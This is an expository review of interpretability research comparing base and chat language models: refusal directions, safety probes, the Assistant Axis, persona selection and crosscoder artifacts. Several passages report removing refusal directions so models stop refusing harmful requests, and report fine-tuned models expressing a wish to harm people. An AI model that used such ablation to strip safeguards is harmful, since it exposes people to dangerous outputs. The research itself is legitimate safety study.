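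High probe scores can partly reflect the test data. When Cao and colleagues used requests from unfamiliar sources, probes on the original chat models scored between 0.83 and 0.96 at the end of the request, even before any fine-tuning. Spelling and vocabulary alone also carry some information about harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest for a classifier that used only short sequences of characters.

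Tsatsos's main finding is that safety probes from base models still worked in four models trained on another model's answers. The safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in these models, but the probes performed almost as well as before, with changes of about 0.01. A transferred probe can therefore work even when the two models' directions only partly overlap.

Steering can fail to produce refusals even when a probe identifies harmful requests perfectly. *Codestral-Mamba-7B* is a code model with little safety training that rarely refuses harmful requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a harmfulness probe with an AUC of 1.00 in this model, but adding the refusal direction never made it refuse. Weak steering changed nothing, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. The model represents harm but apparently has little refusal behaviour for steering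 to amplify.

### How steering can work despite a low cosine

A cosine of 0.155 seems to suggest that one direction could not stand in for the other. The arithmetic is less restrictive. Let b be the base model's proto-refusal direction and c the chat model's refusal direction, both scaled to length one, with b · c = 0.155. Adding c to an activation x moves it by 0.155 along b:

b · (x + c) = b · x + 0.155

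Steering can succeed even when the cosine between the two directions is low. Suppose the base model starts to refuse after a push of size 1 along b. A push of 1/0.155, or about 6.5, along c would then be enough. Researchers often choose the steering strength by trial and error, so they could find a push of this size without noticing how little the directions overlap.

Most of this push, about 6.4 of the 6.5 units, would be at right angles to b. That part might make the text incoherent, as in the code model. It might also produce refusals through some other route, and steering would then succeed for a reason unrelated to the proto-refusal direction.

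Unlike adding a direction, removing one can't be made stronger. Removing the base model's direction b from the chat model's direction c gives c − 0.155b, whose component along c is 1 − 0.155² = 0.976, so removal would take away only 2.4% of the chat model's direction. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that their Tülu model still refused 99% of harmful requests after they removed the base direction, although adding it had made the model refuse most harmless ones.

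Refusal directions within a single chat model can also have low cosines with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a request is incomplete. Many pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. A general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.127, lower than the cosine between the base and chat directions in Olmo 3.

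Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless increased refusals, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Several directions unrelated to safety acted more gradually. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, much like the "incompetent refusals" of base LLaMA 1. A base model and its chat version could likewise have different refusal directions because they refuse in different styles.

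The training method also affects the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, and a form of preference optimisation on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. If post-trained versions of the same base model can differ in this way, a difference between the refusal directions of base and chat models is weak evidence that the base model had no refusal mechanism.

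If adding the chat model's refusal direction makes a base model refuse, the base model's later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal, but the model might never produce the direction on its own. Kissane and colleagues removed the direction from base Qwen and Gemma and showed that both models already relied on it. This is stronger evidence than steering alone that the mechanism predates post-training, and a low cosine similarity in Olmo 3 doesn't contradict it.

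### Explanations that remain

Some of the disagreement could come from real differences between model families. Reblitz-Richardson removed each chat model's own refusal direction by editing its weights. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 0% in Olmo 3 and from 100% to 0% in Qwen 2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. Joad and colleagues also found refusal hard to remove from Llama 3.1, and suggest that the model has redundant paths to refusal.

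Method seems to matter at least as much as model family. Du and colleagues reduced refusals to 1% in the same Llama model by removing the direction from the activations at every layer, whereas Reblitz-Richardson edited one layer. Kissane and colleagues emphasised a shared direction in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, while Du and colleagues emphasised a changed one in the same pairs, so model family can't explain that disagreement.

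Pretraining data is a more plausible cause for OLMo 2 1B. If its pretraining text contained few refusals by an assistant, the base model would have had little to learn a refusal mechanism from. If this explanation is right, the overlap between base and chat directions should be larger for base models that refuse more often. This would be easy to check by running the same prompts on several model families.

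The prompt format can also create a difference between base and chat models. In their main comparison, Weng and colleagues measured the chat models at the start of the answer in the chat format and the base models at the final input token. When they repeated the measurement on six pairs of models with identical inputs and positions, the perceptrons still contributed more to refusal in every chat model, although the distribution of that contribution over the layers varied. The format therefore does not fully explain the increase, but this check did not cover refusal directions.

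Comparing base and chat models at a single layer carries a similar risk. Weng and colleagues found that the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the perceptrons' positive contribution to refusal in base models and 64% in chat models. A comparison at one middle layer may therefore capture different stages of the same process in the two models.

Layer 16 may also not be the best place to control refusal in Olmo 3. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the chat model's refusal direction from the activations at this layer alone, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. The successful weight edit used layer 19. The two interventions also differ in other ways, but the result is a reason to compute the cosine at several layers before drawing conclusions from it.

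Token position could explain more of the disagreement between studies than any other factor. Cao and colleagues trained a control probe to recognise long requests, a property unrelated to harm. After fine-tuning, the probe kept a median of 99% of its separation at the end of the request, but at the last token of the chat format it kept 72% in models that still refused and 58% in models with weakened refusal. Directions at this token seem to change under fine-tuning whatever they represent, so a low cosine similarity there is less surprising.

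The position at the end of the chat format also appears to reflect the model's inclination to refuse, while the position at the end of the request is closer to the content of the request. Cao and colleagues tested the original chat models on harmless prompts written to look harmful, which such models tend to refuse. The probe at the later position classified 47–83% of these prompts as harmful, while the probe at the earlier position classified only 1–6% as harmful.

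There is no particular reason to expect a base model unfamiliar with the chat format to prepare a refusal at the format's last token. The direction measured there could therefore have a low cosine similarity with the chat model's, even if the base model has a refusal direction that becomes active elsewhere, such as at the first word of a reply.

Researchers could test this on base models that refuse about half of harmful requests. Using a dialogue format that the base model handles well, they could compare the harmful requests it refuses with those it answers. Because all of these requests are harmful, the resulting direction would depend less on harmfulness and more on refusal. They could then compare it with a direction computed in the same way from the chat model, and try adding and removing each direction in both models.

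## How much of the assistant persona is already in a base model?

A chat model writes as a helpful AI assistant unless the user asks for another character, while a base model continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be speaking. Researchers call such a character a persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in three chat models and then tested it in base models. Much of the evidence on where the assistant persona comes from concerns this direction.

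### Mapping the characters a chat model can play

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, jester and oracle, and five system prompts telling the model to play each one. They also prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on the speaker's character, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Asking every question with each of a role's five prompts gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 from the default assistant, using a neutral system prompt or none.

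A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the chat model had taken on the role. Lu and colleagues grouped each role's fully played and partly played answers separately and discarded groups with fewer than ten answers. For each remaining group, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all answer tokens to get a role vector, so one role could have two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

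They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 components to cover 70% of the variation among Gemma's role vectors, 8 for Qwen's and 19 for Llama's. The first component was much the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The default assistant was almost at one end of the first component, but nearer the middle of the other components.

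The first component therefore seemed to measure how much a character resembles the assistant. To capture this more directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

a = μ(default) − mean of μ(role)

Here μ(default) is the mean activation over the default assistant's answers, and the second term is the average of the vectors for all fully played roles. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over the component because another model's first component might capture something else.

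Steering a chat model along the axis affects which character it adopts. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

### Two tests in base models

Of the three models, only Gemma 2 27B had a public base version. In the first test, Lu and colleagues ran this base model on the chat model's answers and recomputed the role vectors and components from its activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. In both models, the roles bohemian and bard were near one end of the first component and engineer was near the other, and the default assistant was again at one end.

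Lu and colleagues also compared the two models' vectors for each role, and every pair had a cosine above 0.99. This is less informative than it looks because a role vector is an average of whole activations, which usually have a large part in common whatever the text. Even the vectors for two different roles could therefore be very similar. The components are better evidence because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector before computing them.

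The cosine of 0.93 between the persona vectors is also far above the 0.155 between the base and chat refusal directions in Olmo 3. This is weak evidence that the assistant persona forms earlier in training than refusal, because the two measurements are hardly comparable. The persona vectors are averages over every token of an answer, and both Gemma models processed the same answers, while the Olmo 3 directions come from a single formatting token.

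For the second test, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Base models have not learned to take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them openings of self-descriptions to complete. Three openings were about the speaker's purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to"), and two were about the speaker's traits ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). Each model wrote 400 completions per opening at every steering strength, and a language model sorted the completions into categories.

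Steering towards the assistant made both base models more likely to describe supportive or professional work, such as therapy or consulting. Religious and spiritual purposes became significantly less common. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the axes extracted from the base models "looked very similar" to those of the chat models. However, the steering experiment used only the chat models' axes.

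### Representing an assistant without defaulting to one

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. Their steering results fit this. Moving along the axis in a chat model can change whether the speaker is an AI or a human, while in the base models it changed what kind of human the speaker was.

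However, the experiment was not well suited to finding AI characters. "People would say I am" reads like the start of a personal profile, so a base model will naturally continue it as a person. Also, none of the ten categories for purpose was for computer programs. Lu and colleagues chose the categories after a model had summarised the completions, so AI speakers were probably rare. Any there were would most likely have been classed as "other".

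Neither test shows that a base model has a default assistant. In the first, the chat model wrote all the answers. A consultant's answer differs from a bard's in vocabulary, tone and layout, and a model that predicts text well has to represent such differences, but it can do so without tending to write like a consultant itself. In the second test, the researchers steered the model towards the assistant. As with refusal, this shows that the base model responds to the direction, but not that it would activate the direction on its own.

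A default assistant persona would have to show up in the base model's own writing. Researchers could have a base model answer the 240 questions under plain speaker labels, then compare its activations with those recorded while the same model played different roles. If its answers lay near the assistant end without any description of the speaker, the model would have something like a default assistant. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its mid-training included assistant-like exchanges. For older base models, the result would probably depend on the prompt, as Pythia's refusal rate did.

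Even a chat model's default behavior depends on the format of the prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model continued with computer code instead of writing a poem, as if the sentence had come from a programmer's notebook file. Post-training seems to have tied the assistant persona to the chat format, and the base-model tests do not measure that link.

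### A hybrid model that called itself ChatGPT

Base models may associate assistants with AI more than the steering experiment suggests. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of the chat model, a few at a time. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but was still as direct as the base model.

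When Minder and colleagues asked hybrids of Gemma's base and chat models "Who trained you?", those with few chat layers answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The model correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after chat layers had replaced base layers up to layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network. Minder and colleagues suggest that the chat layers represented the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into ChatGPT because of their training data.

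If this explanation is right, base Gemma learned to associate chatbots with ChatGPT before any post-training, so pretraining supplied part of the assistant's identity as an AI, but with the name ChatGPT instead of Gemma. This is plausible for a model released in 2024, when the web already contained many ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations may also have taught some base models to refuse.

The result comes from a footnote about one small model and one question, so it deserves some caution. The footnote does not give the unmodified base model's answer, which would help show what the chat layers contributed. A hybrid's layers were also never trained together, which could itself produce strange answers.

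Marks and colleagues cite stronger evidence that text about AI influences later assistants. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the post-trained assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. Marks and colleagues also mention that features representing chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a chat model talks to a user. These findings are compatible with the steering results of Lu and colleagues, because a base model can represent AI chatbots without representing them along the Assistant Axis.

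### The assistant has several parts

A single axis represents the assistant as one thing, but the assistant's parts could have different origins. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for these parts in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. They compared the model answering as itself, playing one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. They then steered with each latent that passed their filters and recorded how the text changed.

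Fifteen latents made other speakers more like the assistant. Danilov and colleagues divide them into summoning, nature and trait latents. In the 34-layer model, the first two kinds are most common at layer 9 and trait latents are most common at layer 17.

| Kind of latent | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summoning | The assistant takes over from a character or narrator and comments on the task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
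| Traits | A character keeps its identity but offers help, comforts the user or invites questions | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nature | A character takes on part of the assistant's identity, such as being an AI or being Gemma | 3 | 1 | 1 |

As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each layer. Between 40% and 72% of these had a consistent effect on the text, but none made other speakers more like the assistant. Lu and colleagues describe no such control for their base-model steering, though it would be useful because random directions can evidently have consistent effects on a model's writing.

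Danilov and colleagues did not test the fifteen latents in base Gemma 3, so it is unknown which of them predate post-training. The trait latents seem the most likely to predate it, since therapists and teachers in ordinary text also comfort people and offer help. Post-training is more likely to have added the layer 22 latent for being Gemma. The hybrid model's late switch from ChatGPT to Gemma also suggests this, although it was a different model.

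The study also reveals a limitation of the Assistant Axis. The role-played characters kept many of the assistant's features. For example, a latent for validating the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the assistant and from each of the four characters. The trait latents were almost never active in stories. Suppose that a chat model's activation in any role is the sum of a shared assistant core c and a part s that depends on the role. The core then cancels when Lu and colleagues subtract the roles from the default:

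a = (c + s(default)) − (c + mean of s(role)) = s(default) − mean of s(role)

In practice, characters keep the core to different degrees, so the cancellation would only be partial. But comparing the axis in base and chat models could miss much of what a chat model retains in every role. The two axes could look alike even if post-training created that core.

Danilov and colleagues found no latent that imposes only the assistant's manner of speaking. They attribute this manner to the absence of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character from the inside. The two latents they most closely associate with this mode were active in most role-play and in all the stories they requested, but in fewer than 8% of the assistant's answers. Post-training might therefore have produced some of the assistant's style by making an existing storytelling state less active,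 without adding a new representation.

### Post-training as selection among characters

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model as a general account of these findings. In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which published the account, describes the assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay" and holds that a chat model still simulates a character afterwards.

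A strict version of this account treats training as a form of Bayesian updating. Let x be a prompt, y an answer in the training data, and h a hypothesis about who is speaking. Then:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) P(h | x)

Training a model on an answer raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer. This helps explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can later express a desire to harm people. Malicious speakers are more likely than helpful ones to slip vulnerabilities into code. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a helpful speaker would write it too, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

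Marks and colleagues cite the Assistant Axis as "direct evidence" that post-training selects a region of an existing space of characters. They reason that post-training did not create the axis, because it also exists in base models. The tests by Lu and colleagues support the existence of such a space, but they are weaker evidence for selection because they did not follow the assistant through post-training or measure which character the base model adopts by default. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find mostly inherited representations even if post-training had created many others.

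Selecting among existing characters can also require a new mechanism. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both characters come from pretraining, but the switch between them is new, so researchers who looked only for representations of the characters would miss it.

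Some of the assistant's preferences appear even when the model is writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the chat model tended to favour the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

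If post-training had only changed how the assistant character behaves, there would be no reason for the user's coin to land the way the assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired preferences. They conclude that describing a chat model as purely predicting text is too strong, and point to a small share of features that seem specific to post-trained models. They expect much more post-training to make chat models less like their base models, but they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

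Critics doubt that the account will hold with more reinforcement learning. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that it favours whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would act that way. Weak reinforcement learning may still resemble persona selection because it rewards careful and helpful behaviour, but under strong reinforcement learning "the persona frame completely breaks". The post leaves open where the change occurs and how to measure it. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* likewise considers persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. One commenter replied that, under persona theory, the language model has no values of its own and developers can easily adjust its favourite persona.

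The Assistant Axis experiments can't settle this dispute. Lu and colleagues studied models without reasoning training, apart from Qwen 3, whose reasoning mode they switched off. Their results provide little evidence about models that have gone through much more reinforcement learning.

### Refusal and the Assistant Axis are nearly perpendicular

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis is −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and −0.060 in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, at angles of about 97 and 93 degrees. Refusal and the assistant persona could therefore have different origins, and finding one in a base model is not evidence that the other is there.

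The behaviour of chat models also suggests that the two are largely distinct. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that tell a chat model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much less common, but it raised the refusal rate only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. But a low cosine doesn't rule out an indirect connection, and Pythia's refusals show that a description of an assistant can make a base model much more likely to refuse.

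## Why does a crosscoder call a shared feature "chat-only"?

A crosscoder can reveal differences that researchers were not looking for, unlike the tests for refusal and the assistant persona. An early crosscoder had thousands of latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, so they were natural candidates for features created by post-training. But because of how it is trained, a crosscoder can label a latent "chat-only" even when the base model has the same concept.

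### One dictionary for two models

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the crosscoder to follow features across a model's layers and to compare different models. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, researchers would have to train one on each model and then match up the latents. This is difficult because training is partly random, so two dictionaries can divide up the same activations differently. A crosscoder learns one dictionary shared by the models, so no matching is needed.

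Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activation x(base) from a layer of the base model and x(chat) from the same layer of the chat model. It then computes a single activation z for each latent from the two together:

z = ReLU(e(base) · x(base) + e(chat) · x(chat) + c)

Here e(base) and e(chat) are the latent's encoder vectors, c is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, d(base) and d(chat), which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations:

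x̂(base) = z₁d₁(base) + z₂d₂(base) + …

x̂(chat) = z₁d₁(chat) + z₂d₂(chat) + …

Each sum also includes a constant vector. Both lines use the same weights z, so a latent that is active on a token is active for both models, and only its decoder vectors can differ between them.

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σ z (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

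The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors, then sums the results over all latents. Without the lengths, the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and very long vectors.

If only the chat model has a concept, a base decoder vector for it would increase both the error and the penalty, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Minder and colleagues therefore compare the two lengths with a score called the relative norm difference:

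Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

The score is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0 if the chat vector is zero, and 0.5 if they are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its score is between 0.9 and 1.0, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only between 0 and 0.1. A score of 0.9 means the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector, so a chat-only latent can still have a nonzero base vector. A score of 0.6 means the base vector is four-fifths as long. Latents with scores between these bands have no label.

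### What the first results seemed to show

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. The base-only and chat-only groups each had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, together about 1% of the total. Lindsey and colleagues expected the latents in these two groups to indicate features that the model had "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning".

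Some of the base-only latents activated on conversations between a human and an assistant that differ from the ones Anthropic trains Claude to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Taken at face value, this means that post-training replaces part of the base model's representation of an assistant. That would be a more drastic change than the one Marks and colleagues propose, in which post-training selects among existing characters.

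Lindsey and colleagues presented these results as preliminary. They had picked the examples by hand, and most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, which suggests that they represent the same concept in both models. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or even negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model uses these old concepts in a new way.

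Kissane and colleagues, who had recently found refusals in base models, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. It produced the same three groups, with about 225 chat-only and 60 base-only latents. Gemma's own chat format often broke the base model, so they used plain speaker labels instead. As a result, their crosscoder could not find features tied to the format's special markers.

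One of the base-only latents seemed to be active when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may need to "delete" and replace such outdated representations. However, one of the chat-only latents was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer begins. The two latents are active at nearly the same point in a conversation, so they could be versions of one concept, but Kissane and colleagues did not report comparing the latents' vectors.

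A reader of the post offered another explanation for base-only latents. If fine-tuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could include it in the constant vector for the chat model, which carries no penalty. The feature would then seem to have disappeared from the chat model, although it was always active there.

All these interpretations assume that a zero decoder vector means the model lacks the concept. We can be more confident of the converse, that training should give a model a zero vector for a concept it lacks. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a zero base vector for a concept the base model has, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

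### Complete shrinkage

Suppose that a latent is active with z = 1 and that its concept contributes an amount b to the base model's activation. The crosscoder has to choose a length a for the base decoder vector. Only two parts of the loss depend on this choice, the error in the base reconstruction and the penalty on the vector's length:

(b − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(b − a) + λ, which is zero when a = b − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so the best choice is

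a = max(0, b − λ/2)

The same formula applies to the chat vector, so the penalty shortens both vectors by the same fixed amount, λ/2, and removes a vector completely if the concept's contribution is λ/2 or less.

Suppose λ is 1 and the concept contributes 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the chat model. The base vector shrinks to 0 and the chat vector to 1.5. The relative norm difference is therefore 1, and the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model also has the feature. Leaving the feature out of the base reconstruction adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16, while including it in full would add a penalty of 0.4.

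In this example the base contribution is only a fifth of the chat contribution, so even without a penalty the score would have been 0.9, just inside the chat-only band. The penalty distorts the score much more for concepts that are weak in both models. The table gives two more cases, again with λ = 1.

| Contribution in base model | Contribution in chat model | Score without penalty | Base vector after penalty | Chat vector after penalty | Score after penalty |
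|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.57 |

A concept that contributes 0.5 in the base model and 0.6 in the chat model should count as shared, but the penalty makes it look as if post-training created the concept rather than strengthening it by a fifth. The penalty barely changes the score of a concept that is strong in both models.

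A concept can also be strong in the base model but active less often. Suppose it contributes 2 in both models when active, but is active in the base model on only 40% of the tokens where it is active in the chat model. If the latent is active on all of those tokens, the base vector has to fit an average contribution of 0.8. The penalty shrinks the base vector to 0.3 and the chat vector to 1.5, so the score is 0.9 and the latent counts as chat-only. The latent could therefore get the same label whether the chat model learned a new feature or started using an old one in more situations.

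Ordinary sparse autoencoders also have a shrinkage problem, because an L1 penalty makes their latents weaker than they should be. What makes the problem worse for model diffing is that the crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths separately. It could instead treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector, whose length is

√(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²)

With this joint length, the penalty shortens both vectors by the same proportion. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.6 would become about 0.18 and 0.22, and the score would stay at 0.58. Lindsey and colleagues noted that the joint length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, but they kept the separate lengths, partly because these are better suited to finding features that belong to one model.

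The separation into three groups depends heavily on that choice. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the joint-length penalty produces no exclusive latents. In the simple arithmetic above, a concept that the base model lacked would have a zero base vector under either penalty. The absence of exclusive latents therefore suggests that few concepts were completely absent from one model. This is only weak evidence, because a latent in a real crosscoder can also pick up small contributions from related concepts, which would keep its base vector slightly above zero.

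After shrinkage, the concept is still in the base model's activations, but it becomes part of the reconstruction error, the part that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. This error can be large. Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder that left about 22% of the variance unexplained in each model.

### Latent decoupling

Shrinkage mostly affects concepts that are weak or rare in the base model. Latent decoupling can affect a concept that is equally strong in the base and chat models, because the crosscoder can represent it with two latents instead of one.

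Suppose both models represent a concept on the same tokens, each with a contribution of 1. The crosscoder could use one shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1. When this latent is active with z = 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on exactly the same tokens. The penalty is then λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0), also 2λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same.

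The shared solution has one latent active on each token, while the pair has two. The L1 penalty depends on the total size of the contributions, not on how many latents supply them. BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, is based on limiting the number of active latents, which would favour the shared one.

Minder and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, in which the two models represent the same concept on overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the chat model on 30, and only in the base model on 10. The most informative dictionary would have a separate latent for each case. But a chat-only latent active on 90 tokens and a base-only latent active on 70 would reconstruct the activations just as well.

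| Solution | Latents in the dictionary | Total L1 penalty | Total number of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 3 | 160λ | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 2 | 160λ | 160 |

The L1 penalty is again the same for both solutions, but the misleading one uses one fewer latent. Because the dictionary has a fixed size, training could well favour that solution. The chat-only latent would then be active on 90 tokens, even though the base model also represents the concept on 60 of them.

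Minder and colleagues found direct evidence of this in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, where some chat-only and base-only latents formed pairs whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1. Several other latents can also together reconstruct a chat-only latent's concept in the base model, and looking for matching pairs would miss these cases.

The crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-only latents. To find out how many were wrongly labeled, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, a test that looks for a latent's concept in the base model's activations. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction itself. Later crosscoder studies, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), have often avoided the L1 penalty because of these artifacts.

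### Warning signs in the exclusive latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that exclusive latents behaved strangely before Minder and colleagues published their analysis. They compared a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted a latent as exclusive if one model had more than 95% of the combined length of its decoder vectors. This is stricter than the 0.9 cut-off for the relative norm difference, because it requires the shorter vector to be less than a nineteenth as long as the other.

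The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. A feature that fine-tuning added for a particular purpose, such as declining a certain kind of request, should be active only occasionally. Many of the exclusive latents were also hard to interpret because they responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were of similar kinds. For example, when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with an assistant, exclusive latents for both models responded to text about chatbot behaviour. If these latents represented what fine-tuning had added and removed, such a close match in number would be a strange coincidence. Latent decoupling would explain the match, since a concept that splits into a pair adds one exclusive latent to each model.

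Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for explanations with toy models. They generated artificial activations for two models from a known list of features, some shared and some in only one model, so they could compare the crosscoder's results with the right answer.

### Competition for dictionary space

One toy setup had 300 features shared by both models and 75 exclusive to each, 450 in total. Its crosscoder had 4,096 latents, far more than the number of features, and exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Another setup had 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in total, but its crosscoder had only 1,024 latents. There, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

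Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by features competing for a limited number of latents in the dictionary. Suppose representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that has it. A shared latent then reduces the loss by 4 each time it is active, and an exclusive latent reduces it by 2, so the exclusive latent would have to be active twice as often to be equally useful. When latents are scarce, exclusive features that are rarely active don't get their own.

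This factor of two seems too small to explain a tenfold difference. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive latents also have to encode more information to be worth including, which would make one latent respond to several unrelated concepts. This is consistent with how hard they are to interpret. Real models probably resemble the crowded toy model, because even Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoders have far too few latents to cover everything a model represents.

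The competition also occurs without the L1 penalty. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes the same bias towards shared latents in crosscoders that use BatchTopK. In an example from Minder and colleagues, training favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2.

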